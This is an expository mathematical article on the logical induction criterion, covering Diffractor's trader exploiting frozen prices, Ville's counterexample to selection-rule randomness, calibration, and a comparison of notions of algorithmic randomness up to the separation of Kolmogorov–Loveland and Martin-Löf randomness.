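The proof needs bits that the theory leaves completely open. Diffractor suggested building them from consistency statements, starting with Con(PA) and the consistency of Peano arithmetic with Con(PA) added as an axiom. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher on logical induction, commented on the post that the second statement implies the first. No consistent world can therefore make the first false and the second true.

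In a nested list of m such statements, only m + 1 of the 2ᵐ strings remain possible, each made up of ones followed by zeros. One of these still costs at most 1/(m + 1), so the trader's best value is at least m and the trader still exploits the market. But the claim about a single world can fail, because only countably many infinite patterns remain. A reasoner can give every one of them positive probability, which bounds the trader's gain in any given world.

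Eisenstat's repair uses sentences that diagonalize against themselves. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat had used a similar device in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* (2015) to stop a theory from refuting any finite description of how a certain probability distribution behaves. For bits, the device can define a sequence by searching the proofs of Peano arithmetic for one showing that this very sequence does not begin with some string s. If there is such a proof, the sequence is the s from the first one, followed by zeros. Otherwise, the sequence is all zeros.

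Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the sequence does not begin with some string, and let s be the string in the first such proof. Peano arithmetic could then also prove that this proof comes first, and hence that the sequence does begin with s, which would make it inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot rule out any string, though it does prove that the sequence begins with exactly one string of each length.

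The search in fact never succeeds, so the sequence is all zeros. Any world with a different sequence contains a false sentence of arithmetic. The criterion still counts gains in such a world, because no theorem ever excludes it.

### Why Ville's inequality does not protect frozen prices

By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1/8 chance of ever reaching 8. One plus the value of Diffractor's trader at fair-coin prices is never negative and averages 1 over all worlds on every day, yet it reaches 8 in every world.

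The inequality holds for each day separately. On day 12 the trader has eight shares of the string 101, and the chance that they pay is 1/8. But the step from one day to the next fails, because a martingale's capital today must equal the average of its capital tomorrow, given whatever determines today's capital. On day 5 the trader holds four shares of the string 10, so its capital is 4 in the worlds that begin with 10. On day 6 it has exchanged them for four shares of 11, so its capital in those worlds is certain to be 0.

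In the proof of Ville's inequality, the bettor can stop as soon as its capital reaches the target. Diffractor's trader cannot, because no bit has been revealed and it cannot tell which purchase was the winning one. It sells the winning shares back for a quarter or an eighth of what they are worth in the actual world, and the losing ones for more than they are worth. It never has more cash than the dollar it started with.

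The link Svozil uses between bounded-credit traders and martingales requires each bet to settle before the next begins. In Svozil's markets, the asset rises or falls by a fixed percentage each period, so each price move settles the trader's position and reveals one bit. When prices on sentences are frozen, a trader can hold and resell shares in facts that nobody has learned, so the link fails.

A logical inductor's prices can fall between when Diffractor's trader buys and when it resells. The trader loses a little each time this happens, and enough such losses would leave the trader's value with no lower bound. Diffractor concluded that the criterion seems to restrict how prices approach their limit, rather than the limit itself.

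*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* supports this reading with a different kind of trader. Its example uses two logical inductors and a list of sentences, the nth of which is true exactly if the first inductor prices it below 1/2 on day n. The first inductor's prices for these sentences approach 1/2. The second inductor withstands traders with enough time to simulate the first, and it prices the true sentences near 1 and the false ones near 0. A market that averages the two inductors' prices therefore prices the true sentences at about 3/4 and the false ones at about 1/4, which reveals which are true. A trader can buy at 3/4 or sell at 1/4, wait for the process to settle the sentence, and repeat, making about $0.25 each time.

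The averaged prices converge to coherent limit beliefs, since both inductors' prices do, but the averaged market is still exploitable. The flaw here is clearly in the market, because the trader collects its winnings before it bets again and ends up richer in every plausible world. A better definition of exploitation would have to include this trader and exclude Diffractor's.

### Two proposed weakenings

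Diffractor suggested two ways to do this. One is to count a trader's gains only if the set of worlds where they are unbounded has positive probability under some appropriate measure. The other is to require that the trader's value tend to infinity, which would exclude a trader whose value reaches ever higher peaks but keeps returning to −1.

The probability requirement fails on its own. At fair-coin prices, the trader's peaks are unbounded in every world, and therefore with probability 1. At other coherent prices, the peaks are unbounded in every world whose individual probability is zero, because the prices of that world's initial strings tend to zero. Frozen prices could be safe from this trader only if they put all their probability on countably many worlds.

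The limit beliefs of a logical inductor do not satisfy the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, on bits that the axioms leave undetermined, these beliefs give every string at least a fixed fraction of its weight under the universal semimeasure, and hence at least a fixed fraction of its fair-coin probability. The same fraction applies to larger sets of worlds. Worlds that each have probability zero therefore have positive probability together, and Diffractor's trader has unbounded gains in all of them.

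Requiring the value to tend to infinity excludes Diffractor's trader, whose value is −1 on most days. That trader cannot use the savings rule that turns high peaks into lasting gains, because a bettor has to know it is at a peak to put money aside. But Eisenstat sketched another trader that this requirement does not exclude.

At fair-coin prices, Eisenstat's idea amounts to taking the bettor from the proof of Ville's theorem and having it hold long-dated shares instead of betting bit by bit. On day n the trader buys one share in "the first n bits are all 1" for 2⁻ⁿ dollars and never sells, so the value of its holdings tends to infinity if every bit is 1.

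A trader that does not know the frozen prices in advance has to search for suitable sentences. It looks for φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that, for each n, the conjunction of the first n has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and it spends 2⁻ⁿ dollars on that conjunction. This buys at least one share each time, so the trader's value tends to infinity if all the sentences are true together. If the trader notices that a conjunction is too expensive, it sells that one and every later one for what it paid and picks a new sentence. Increasingly precise tests of the prices eventually settle each choice. Eisenstat did not work out how to make the strategy continuous but thought this would be routine. The sentences also have to be consistent with one another, which the trader could ensure by choosing strings from the repaired tree.

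Eisenstat's trader wins only on a null set, because the conjunctions' probabilities shrink to zero. The probability requirement would therefore exclude it, so it is natural to adopt both requirements and call a trader an exploiter only if its value tends to infinity on a set of positive probability.

If the measure is the reasoner's own, every coherent frozen state passes this combined test. The proof is a short derivation and not something that Diffractor or Eisenstat stated. Let P be the frozen probabilities and suppose a trader's value never falls below −b. Every trade takes place at a price equal to the sentence's probability, so the average of Vₙ under P is zero on every day. Fatou's lemma, a standard result about non-negative quantities, then gives

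E[lim inf (Vₙ + b)] ≤ lim inf E[Vₙ + b] = b,

where E is the average under P and lim inf is the level that a sequence eventually stays above, up to any small margin. If Vₙ tended to infinity on a set of positive probability, the left side would be infinite. It is at most b, so the set must be null.

This argument places no limit on the trader's computing power. Against frozen prices, the combined test has the same result whether it admits every conceivable bettor or only those that run in polynomial time, and it requires only coherence. A reasoner could therefore pass while being certain that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Traders could collect free shares of Con(PA) forever, but their gains would lie in worlds to which the reasoner gives probability zero. Together, the two weakenings keep the no-arbitrage side of the criterion but lose the Occamian side.

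Using a measure other than the reasoner's own would restore some protection. Suppose frozen prices treat each open bit as a 1 with probability 0.999, and the test weights worlds by fair-coin probability. A trader buys one share in "at most three quarters of the first n bits are ones" for each of n = 10, 20, 30 and so on. Together the shares cost far less than a cent, and with fair-coin probability 1 all but finitely many pay out, so these prices fail the test. A logical inductor's limit beliefs would pass, because any set with positive fair-coin probability also has positive probability under them. The difficulty is justifying the choice of measure, which Diffractor left open.

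### A criterion under which traders must make the money

Abram Demski has described a different weakening of the criterion in online comments but has not published it. Under this weak criterion, a trader counts as an exploiter only if it actually makes the money. He does not define this formally, but one natural reading is that the profit must exist in every plausible world. The traders used to prove convergence and coherence would then still count, as would the one that exploits the average of two inductors. Diffractor's trader would not, because on every day it is down a dollar in some plausible worlds.

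Demski credits Eisenstat with most of the work on a theorem relating the weak criterion to the original one. Demski's 2021 and 2024 statements of the theorem differ.

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | Can meet the weak criterion | Can meet it, so a logical inductor's limit can count as a weak inductor |
| When the two criteria agree | For pricing rules that meet the weak criterion under every deductive process, whether or not they are computable | Whenever the inductor is computable |
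| Demski's caveat | Stated from memory; may need further technical assumptions | A rough description that does not quite capture the theorem |

The 2021 statement concerns a universal version of the criterion, in which a rule takes the deductive process's output so far and returns prices. The rule must not be exploitable by traders, whatever the process turns out to be. Demski thinks Garrabrant and colleagues should have made this version central. A rule for a single process can have the answers built in, which Demski describes as foreknowledge rather than induction.

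Prices frozen at fair-coin values can meet the weak criterion for one process but not for every process, so universality makes the criterion stronger. If the process never reveals a bit, no trader can make a profit in every plausible world, because the average value of its holdings is always zero. If the process reveals that the first bit is 1, a trader can buy that bit at $0.50 every day and gain $0.50 each time.

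The same example counts against taking the 2024 statement literally. In a language containing only the bits, with a process that reveals nothing, frozen fair-coin prices are computable. They meet the weak criterion, at least if making money means a profit in every plausible world, but Diffractor's trader exploits them under the original criterion. So computability alone does not make the two criteria agree, and the theorem needs a further condition, such as universality or a theory for which no coherent prices are computable.

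Neither version has a published proof, and when another commenter asked whether Demski had written up the weak criterion, the answer was "not yet". If the 2021 statement is right, the choice between the two criteria makes no difference to a reasoner that must handle any deductive process. The weak criterion would only admit some new belief states for particular theories, including limit beliefs.

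Readers disagree about how serious a problem Diffractor's result is. One commenter said they had abandoned logical induction because traders can exploit the probabilities it converges to. In August 2018 a reader of Garrabrant's history asked whether the criterion should change because of the result, but got no answer in that discussion. Demski wrote in 2021 that the result was puzzling but "far from damning". Demski guessed that it bothers people because updates should lead toward a state of maximal knowledge. Logical inductors fit that idea in another way, since they come to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. When a commenter called Diffractor's result a barrier about as troublesome as diagonalization, Demski replied in 2024 that the weak criterion seemed more natural than the original.

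The result does little harm to the criterion as a test of computable reasoning methods, since no program could compute the limit beliefs for arithmetic. It is more serious if the criterion is supposed to define rational belief, because a reasoner that had finished all its thinking and held coherent, undogmatic beliefs would count as irrational due to gains that no trader could collect.

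## Bettors who only select which outcomes to count

The traders in the logical induction criterion can choose how much to stake and when to resell. A much weaker adversary only selects some of the outcomes and checks whether their frequency matches the price. This selection test was the first precise version of the idea that no gambling system can beat a random sequence. It still appears in tests of forecasters and in the theorems on how logical inductors price sentences that look random.

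### From von Mises to Church

In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed defining probability as the frequency of an outcome in an endless, disorderly sequence of trials, which he called a collective. Bienvenu and colleagues state his two axioms for sequences of bits. The share of ones must converge to some number p, and it must converge to the same p in every infinite subsequence picked out by a selection rule. A **selection rule** determines from the earlier bits alone whether to select the next one. In the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … half the bits are ones, but a rule that selects every second bit, starting with the first, gets only ones, so the sequence is not a collective.

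When such a check fails, a bettor can make money. Suppose the share of ones among the selected bits keeps returning to 60 percent while the price stays at 1/2. A bettor stakes a tenth of its capital on 1 at each selected bit, which multiplies the capital by 1.1 if the bit is 1 and by 0.9 if it is 0. Whenever 60 percent of the selected bits so far are ones, its capital has grown by an average of 1.5 percent per bet. If the share converges to 1/2 instead, staking a constant fraction drives the capital to zero.

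*From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales* (Zaffora Blando, 2015) reports an exact version of this link. Outcome frequencies converge to 1/2 under every computable selection rule if and only if no computable bettor can win without limit by always staking either a fixed fraction of its capital or nothing.

Von Mises did not specify which rules to allow. In 1933 Erich Kamke objected that if every rule counts, there are no collectives. If a sequence has infinitely many ones, the list of their positions is itself a rule, and it selects only ones. Others, including the philosopher Karl Popper, proposed allowing only rules that look at a fixed number of preceding bits. But an algorithm can easily produce a sequence that passes all of these checks, and von Mises did not accept that a predictable sequence could be random.

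Abraham Wald compromised in 1936 by allowing any countable family of rules. If a rule selects infinitely many tosses of a fair coin, the selected tosses are also fair, so their frequency of heads has probability zero of failing to converge to 1/2. The probability that any of countably many rules produces such a failure is also zero, so almost every sequence passes every rule's check. Wald thought a countable family was enough because any formal language can express only countably many rules.

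Alonzo Church objected that this depends on an arbitrary choice of language. He wrote in 1940 that for a roulette player, "a system is unusable which corresponds to a mathematical function known to exist" but which nobody can calculate. Church therefore allowed only computable rules, and a sequence is now called **Church stochastic** if the bits selected by each such rule have a limiting frequency of 1/2. No computable sequence qualifies, because a computable rule could calculate each bit in advance and select only the 1s.

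### Ville's counterexample

Church's definition guards against every computable selection rule, but Ville had already proved that no countable family of rules is enough. For any such family, there is a sequence in which the frequency of ones tends to 1/2 in every infinite subsequence the rules select, but the running share of ones in the whole sequence never falls below 1/2.

With finitely many rules, the construction is short. It builds the sequence one bit at a time, grouping positions selected by exactly the same rules and giving each group the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, … in turn. For example, if rule A selects every bit and rule B selects each bit that follows a 1, then the positions that follow a 1 form one group and the rest form another.

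| Position | Selected by | Bit | Ones minus zeros so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A and B | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A and B | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | A and B | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | A and B | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | A | 0 | 0 |

Each 0 follows a matching 1 in the same group, so the zeros never outnumber the ones. Each rule selects either all of a group or none of it, and at any point a group has at most one more 1 than it has 0s. With n rules, a single rule selects at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups, so the ones it selects never outnumber the zeros by more than 2ⁿ⁻¹, and their share tends to 1/2.

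With infinitely many rules this can fail, because every position might belong to a group that never occurs again, and then every bit would be a 1. It also does not work to add the rules one at a time, each after the frequencies for the earlier ones have come close to 1/2. A rule may stop selecting before its frequency is close enough, and the construction cannot wait for it to select again, because that might happen much later or never.

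*Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* (Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, 2006) solves this by numbering the rules and ignoring, at each position, those above a cutoff. It chooses the cutoffs so that a rule must take part at least 3ⁱ times under cutoff i before it takes part under cutoff i + 1. Rules numbered up to i can form at most 2ⁱ groups. The number of unpaired 1s therefore grows roughly like 2ⁱ, while the number of selected bits grows at least like 3ⁱ, so the unpaired share tends to zero.

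The resulting sequence breaks the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the count of ones strays from its average. With probability 1, the number of ones in n tosses of a fair coin exceeds n/2 by nearly √(n ln ln n / 2) infinitely often, and falls below n/2 by nearly as much infinitely often. For a million tosses, this is about 1,150. In Ville's sequence, the number of ones never falls below n/2. It also stays too close to n/2. By replacing 3ⁱ with a faster-growing function, Lieb and colleagues can keep the lead of the ones below a constant multiple of n^ε for any chosen ε > 0, or even of ln n.

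Wald had himself published a construction of this kind to show that collectives exist. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that the ones never fall behind in Wald's sequence either. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who presented Ville's objection at a conference in Geneva in 1937, did not mention this.

### The bettor that selection rules leave out

A bettor who may vary its stakes can win an unlimited amount on any sequence in which the ones never fall behind the zeros. Zaffora Blando's argument for this depends on how the lead, the number of ones minus the number of zeros, changes as the sequence continues.

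If the lead does not tend to infinity, then after some time N it never falls below some level ℓ but returns to ℓ infinitely often. From then on, the next bit must be a 1 whenever the lead equals ℓ. A bettor who stakes everything on 1 at those moments doubles its capital each time without risk. In the table's sequence the lead returns to 0 every four bits, so this bettor doubles its capital every four bits.

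If the lead tends to infinity, a bettor with £1 can stake £1 on 1 every time. Its capital is always £1 plus the lead, so the bettor never goes into debt and its capital grows without limit. A bettor who does not know which case applies, or the values of ℓ and N, can divide its starting capital among all the possibilities.

For a Church stochastic sequence, the bettor with the £1 stakes is enough. "Select the next bit whenever the lead equals ℓ after time N" is a computable selection rule. If the lead kept returning to ℓ, the rule would select only ones, which Church stochasticity rules out, so the lead must tend to infinity. The successful bettor stakes the same sum each time, so the fraction of its capital at stake shrinks as its capital grows. A bettor who always staked a tenth of its capital on the same sequence would be ruined.

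A frequency check therefore restricts what counts as a gain as well as who may bet. It detects a bettor whose average profit per bet stays above some fixed positive level, but misses one whose total profit grows without limit while the average tends to zero.

Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change his theory. Wald questioned whether every property that holds with probability 1 matters as much as the convergence of frequencies. Zaffora Blando, following the logician Michiel van Lambalgen, defends von Mises by arguing that he wanted only enough disorder to support a frequency interpretation of probability, and that the law of the iterated logarithm has no such interpretation for him. This is a reasonable defense of a theory of frequencies, but it does not help a betting criterion, because von Mises had justified his second axiom by the failure of gambling systems, and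 Ville could reply that a system that varies its stakes is still a gambling system.

### Calibration

Calibration extends von Mises' condition, which compares outcomes with a single fixed price, to a forecaster whose prices change. Forecasts p₁, p₂, … for outcomes x₁, x₂, … are **calibrated** for a selection rule if the average of xᵢ − pᵢ over the selected rounds tends to 0, or if the rule selects only finitely many rounds. Vovk and Shafer allow the rule to use the current forecast and all earlier forecasts and outcomes. For example, a rule might select the days on which a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain between 50 and 75 percent. If the forecasts on those days average 60 percent, calibration requires rain on about 60 percent of them in the long run.

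When every forecast is 1/2, this calibration condition is the same as von Mises' condition. A forecaster who always quotes 1/2 for one of Ville's sequences is calibrated for every rule on the list, even though a bettor can win an unlimited amount at those prices.

Vovk and Shafer therefore object that research on calibrated forecasting "stays too close to von Mises" and, in their view, is needlessly complicated as a result. That research first required calibration over the whole sequence, then over more and more subsequences. Vovk and Shafer instead require the forecaster to keep a betting strategy from winning without limit. For each selection rule, they take a strategy that wins without limit whenever the average error does not approach zero, and have it bet only on the rounds the rule selects. They then combine these strategies into one. A forecaster who withstands the combined strategy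 is calibrated for every rule, and the combination can also include a bet on the law of the iterated logarithm. The forecaster may have to randomize, because even calibration can be impossible otherwise.

Martingales also replaced selection rules in the theory of randomness for forecasts. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging forecasts only by the predictions and outcomes, ignoring any model behind the predictions. His first definition used selection rules, and he only briefly described an alternative based on martingales. Vovk and Shen's *Prequential Randomness* works out that alternative. The bettor sees each forecast before betting at that price, and the record counts as random if no lower semicomputable strategy wins without limit.

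### Sentences that look random to a logical inductor

Logical induction uses selection to define when a sequence of sentences looks random. The sentences φ₁, φ₂, … must all be decidable, meaning that the background theory proves or refutes each one, and a program must generate φₙ in time polynomial in n. A **weighting** assigns each day n a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. A polynomial-time program writes a formula for each weight, and the weight may depend continuously on the market's prices up to that day.

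Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if not. The sentences are **pseudorandom** with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

A weight of 1 selects a sentence and a weight of 0 skips it, just as von Mises' rules select or skip bits. Weights in between count a sentence in part. The definition is therefore a version of von Mises' second axiom for polynomial-time selection. If the sentences are pseudorandom with frequency p, the price Pₙ(φₙ) that a logical inductor gives the nth sentence on day n converges to p.

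Roughly, if those prices kept falling below p by some margin, a trader could buy on just those days. About a fraction p of its shares would pay out, so its average profit would be at least the margin. The standard example is a sequence of claims, where the nth claim is that a certain digit of π is a 7. The digit's position grows too fast with n for anyone to calculate the digit by day n. If no weighting can pick out the sevens, the nth claim's price on day n tends to 10 percent as n grows, even though each claim's price later goes to 0 or 1.

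The theorem does not cover sentences whose frequency of truth never converges. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block are true or all are false, depending on whether some distant digit of π is even. Each new block is larger than all the earlier blocks combined, so the frequency keeps swinging. A second theorem handles such cases by testing only patient weightings. The waiting time is given by a function f, where f(n) > n and f(n) can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). A weighting is patient if the total weight it places on days n to f(n) stays below a fixed bound for all n, so it cannot put much weight on one block before that block's outcome is known.

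The second theorem also allows a different target pₙ for each day. The targets must be rational numbers and, like the weights, may depend on the prices. If the weighted average of pᵢ − tᵢ tends to 0 for every patient weighting, then Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ tends to 0. For the blocks, this means the prices tend to 1/2, provided the digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. For every weighting of the kind described above, the weighted average of Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. It always converges if feedback arrives in time. This means that there is an increasing waiting-time function f such that the weighting uses only days of the form f(n), and a program can decide the sentence for day f(n) in time proportional to f(n + 1).

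Ville's objection applies to Church's definition because Church made selection the whole standard that a sequence must meet. It does not apply in the same way to the pseudorandomness theorems, which use selection only in their assumption about the sentences. A weaker test is an advantage there because more sequences pass it. The reasoner itself still has to withstand traders who vary their stakes.

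Those traders impose a further requirement that is not in the theorems. Suppose a sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency 1/2, but the true ones so far never number fewer than the false ones, and their lead tends to infinity. Suppose also that the deductive process settles each sentence before the next day. By the first theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1/2. If it were exactly 1/2 every day, a trader who bought one share a day would exploit the market, since its settled profit would always be half the lead.

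A logical inductor must therefore price these sentences slightly above 1/2 often enough to stop this trader. If eₙ is the amount by which the nth price exceeds 1/2, the trader's settled profit after n days is half the lead, minus the sum e₁ + … + eₙ. The market is safe from this trader only if that profit is bounded above or the trader's losses are unbounded, and both cases require the sum to be unbounded. Excesses of about 1/n, for example, shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. The prices then converge to 1/2, so no theorem about their limit can distinguish them from prices of exactly 1/2, but a trader who buys every day earns a different profit in the two cases.

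## Classes of computable bettors and what each detects

Ville objected to Church's definition because gamblers can vary their stakes. Even when bettors may do so, "a bettor that a program can carry out" has several meanings, depending on whether the program must answer in every world, whether it must take the bits in order, and how fast it has to win. For each class of bettors, the theory of algorithmic randomness has a name for the worlds in which none of them wins, and these are also the worlds in which a reasoner meets a betting criterion restricted to that class.

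### Safety as randomness

A reasoner that updates a prior P is safe from a class of bettors in a world x exactly when no bettor in the class wins without limit by betting on x at the reasoner's prices. Such a world is called random for P relative to that class.

A world is random in this sense when it fits the prior, even if it looks orderly. For example, the world of all ones is random for the prior that gives probability 1/2 each to all ones and all zeros, but it is as far from random as possible for the prior of independent fair coin tosses.

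All the classes below are countable, so a reasoner gives probability zero to the set of worlds that are random relative to one class but not another. It therefore cannot use its own probabilities to choose which class to guard against. Most theorems in this area are about fair coins, so from here on P is the fair-coin measure unless stated otherwise.

Svozil makes the link between martingales and traders with limited credit exact. Let S be the asset's current price, ε the fraction by which it moves in each period, and s the string that records rises as ones and falls as zeros. A trader has credit C if its running gain G(s) never drops below −C in any price history. The traders that programs can carry out with exact rational positions then correspond one to one to the martingales with exactly computed rational values that start at C. The capital and the number of shares held after s are

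d(s) = C + G(s) and w(s) = (d(s1) − d(s0)) / (2εS).

One bettor always stakes half its capital on a 1. If it has £1, the share price is £100 and each move is 10 percent, it holds 1/(2 × 0.1 × 100) = 0.05 shares and gains or loses £0.50 on the next move.

Without a credit limit, a trader could double its stake after every loss and come out ahead at every rise. Its winnings would then grow without limit in every world with infinitely many rises, so almost no world would count as random.

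### Six notions of randomness

The table lists the main notions from weakest to strongest. A schedule is a computable function h(n) that never decreases and tends to infinity.

| Notion | Bettor | What counts as winning | A regularity it catches that the notion above misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtz | Computable, answers in every world | From some point on, capital stays above a schedule | (Weakest notion listed) A zero at every second position |
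| Schnorr | The same | Capital exceeds a schedule infinitely often | A share of ones that keeps falling to 10 percent |
| Computable | The same | Capital is unbounded | An unlimited gain slower than every schedule |
| Partial computable | May never answer in some worlds | Capital is unbounded | Clues that are safe to use only if they are true |
| Kolmogorov–Loveland | Computable, chooses which unread bit to bet on | Capital is unbounded | Two halves that both have short descriptions |
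| Martin-Löf | Lower semicomputable | Capital is unbounded | Equations between bits at hidden positions |

Each notion implies all those above it, and none of these implications reverses. The last separation, between Kolmogorov–Loveland and Martin-Löf randomness, dates only from November 2026.

### Winning on schedule

Several of these notions can also be defined by tests. A **Martin-Löf test** is a sequence of open sets G₁, G₂, …, where a program lists the strings that define each Gₙ and the probability of Gₙ is at most 2⁻ⁿ. A world fails the test if it lies in every Gₙ. *Subcomputable Schnorr Randomness* (2016) defines a **Schnorr test** as a Martin-Löf test in which a program can also compute the probability of each Gₙ. A **Kurtz test** is stricter still, since the program must print a complete finite list of strings for each Gₙ and stop.

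The extra condition on Schnorr tests makes the corresponding bettor computable. The bettor in the proof of Ville's theorem buys a ticket on each Gₙ, and its capital depends on the probability of Gₙ given the bits so far. If a program can compute the total probability of Gₙ, it can tell when the strings in Gₙ it hasn't yet listed are too improbable to matter, so it can also compute the ticket's value. For a Martin-Löf test, a program can only approximate that value from below.

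Kurtz and Schnorr randomness differ in how consistently a bettor's capital must stay above its schedule. A world that is Kurtz random but not Schnorr random can be built from a list of all pairs of a computable bettor and a schedule, with each pair appearing infinitely often. For each pair in turn, the construction adds bits on which the bettor does not gain, until the schedule exceeds the bettor's capital. It then adds nine times as many zeros as there are bits so far. The world is Kurtz random because no computable bettor's capital stays above a schedule, but it is not Schnorr random because the share of ones repeatedly falls to 10 percent or less.

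Suppose the share of 0s in a sequence reaches at least 90% infinitely often. A bettor who starts with capital 1 and always stakes half its capital on a 0 has at least 1.34ⁿ at those moments, where n is the number of bits so far. It may lose heavily in between, but it beats the schedule 1.3ⁿ infinitely often. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* reports Schnorr's general result that some computable bettor wins exponentially fast whenever the share of 1s fails to converge to 1/2.

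A world that is Schnorr random but not computably random has a flaw that some computable bettor can exploit, but only very slowly. The bettor wins without limit, yet for each schedule, even one as slow as ln ln n, its capital eventually stays at or below that schedule.

A bettor can win this slowly only in a world that contains a lot of information. Suppose a computable bettor wins without limit in x, and let f(k) be the number of bits after which its capital first reaches k. A program that can read x can compute f. If f does not eventually outgrow every computable function, there is an increasing computable function g with f(k) < g(k) for infinitely many k. For each of these k, the bettor's capital reaches k before bit g(k) arrives, so the bettor wins in Schnorr's sense on the schedule that reaches k at bit g(k).

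Computability theorists call a world high if a program reading it can compute a function that eventually outgrows every computable one (Franklin and Porter, 2020, *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*). Nies, Stephan and Terwijn, in *Randomness, Relativization and Turing degrees*, prove that Schnorr, computable and Martin-Löf randomness coincide for all worlds that are not high. They also show that every high world has the same computational power as some worlds that separate the three notions. A world that records the truth value of every sentence of arithmetic is high, because those truth values determine whether each program halts. The differences between these notions can therefore matter for bets on arithmetic.

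Computable randomness is less sensitive to the definition of winning. Peretz (2013), in *Effective Martingales with Restricted Wagers*, compares three definitions: the bettor's capital tends to infinity, the bettor spends an unlimited amount along the way, or the bettor's capital oscillates forever. If stakes can be any rational number, all three give the same random worlds. For example, suppose a bettor's capital keeps falling below *a* and rising above *b*. A second bettor can copy the first one's bets from each fall below *a* until the next rise above *b*, then spend the gain of *b* − *a*.

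### Programs that may never answer

A partial computable bettor is a program that may run forever on some strings without answering. It wins in a world if it answers on every string that begins that world and its capital there is unbounded. Klaus Ambos-Spies showed in 1998 that such bettors can win in some worlds where no bettor that answers on every string wins.

The following construction shows why. Number all programs, and let aₖ be 1 if the kth program is a bettor that gives an answer on every string, and 0 otherwise. No program can compute aₖ for every k. But a program given the first k values can combine the bettors among the first k programs into a single bettor and calculate its capital. Schnorr showed that it is enough to consider bettors whose capital is always a rational number.

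We now write the answers into the world. Suppose we encode the next answer in a block of m bits. The combined bettor's average capital over the 2ᵐ possible blocks equals its current capital, so on at least two of them its capital grows by a factor of at most 2ᵐ/(2ᵐ − 1). The first of these blocks encodes 0 and the second encodes 1. We then add one more bit after the block, chosen so that the combined bettor does not gain. If m increases by one each time, the product of all the factors is finite, and each new bettor can join the combination with a small enough share to keep the total bounded. Therefore, no total computable bettor wins without limit in this world.

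A partial computable bettor does win there. It decodes each answer without betting, works out which further bit must follow, and bets all its capital on that bit, doubling its capital each time. In another world, a block might encode the false claim that some program is a total bettor, and the partial bettor would then wait forever for that program's output.

### Bettors who read ahead

A Kolmogorov–Loveland bettor may take the bits in any order, and it can base each choice of bit and bet on everything it has read. For example, it can read a later bit without betting and use it to bet on an earlier one. Petrović (2026), in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?*, requires such a bettor to give an answer whatever bits it has read.

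Requiring bettors to be total does not weaken them if they can read ahead. Any bettor can be replaced by two, one that copies its bets on even-numbered bits and one that copies its bets on odd-numbered bits. The original bettor's growth factor is the product of theirs, so if it wins without limit, at least one of them does too. When the bettor copying the even bets has to wait for a program that may never halt, it can read odd-numbered bits further on while it waits. It therefore always has a next move, which makes it total even if the original bettor was not.

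Petrović describes a more powerful use of reading ahead. Suppose the even-numbered bits and the odd-numbered bits of a world both fail the same Martin-Löf test. One bettor reads even-numbered bits until the test's program has listed a string for Gₘ that matches the start of the even half. By then the program has listed only finitely many strings for Gₘ, with a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ, and the bettor bets that the odd half begins with one of them. A second bettor does the same with the halves exchanged. At each level m, the program lists a matching string for one half no later than for the other. The bettor that reads the other half therefore has the right string on its list, and it multiplies the money it set aside for that level by about 2ᵐ.

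A world can have this flaw and still be partial computably random. Petrović builds one by always adding a bit on which a combination of the first n bettors does not gain. For each bettor, the construction needs only a short guess about whether and where it will stop answering. A short list of these guesses determines a much longer string. If the string is long enough, the list is also much shorter than either half, so both halves fail a Martin-Löf test.

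### Equations at hidden positions

Whether Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness equals Martin-Löf randomness was a prominent open problem for decades. Wolfgang Merkle and colleagues proved in 2006 that if a computable rule splits a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence into two infinite parts, at least one part is Martin-Löf random. Kastermans and Lempp showed in *Comparing notions of randomness* that two restricted versions of Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness are weaker than Martin-Löf randomness. Petrović (2022) points out in *Betting strategies with bounded splits* that no single Kolmogorov–Loveland bettor can win on every sequence that fails a Martin-Löf test, but this left open whether two bettors could cover all such sequences between them.

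Liu and Meng (2026) proved in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* that Martin-Löf randomness is strictly stronger than Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness. They developed the proof with help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The November 30, 2026 version of Petrović's paper still describes the question as open.

The construction uses parity equations, such as a requirement that three fair bits have an even sum. Any two of the bits are independent, but together they determine the third. A bettor who knows which three positions are involved can read two of the bits and double its capital by betting on the last, but a bettor cannot use the equation without knowing the positions. A test can still check the equation afterwards, because all of the world's bits are available and the test does not have to bet.

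The test covers every system of equations whose description is short enough relative to its number of equations. Each independent equation halves the probability, so a system of r independent equations holds with probability 2⁻ʳ. There are 2ᵈ programs of length d, so the systems they describe with at least r equations have a combined probability of at most 2ᵈ⁻ʳ. For example, systems of at least 300 equations with 100-bit descriptions have a combined probability of at most 2⁻²⁰⁰. For level m, Liu and Meng admit a system with a d-bit description only if it has at least 2d + m + 1 equations. The probabilities then add up to at most 2⁻ᵐ over all lengths d, as a Martin-Löf test requires.

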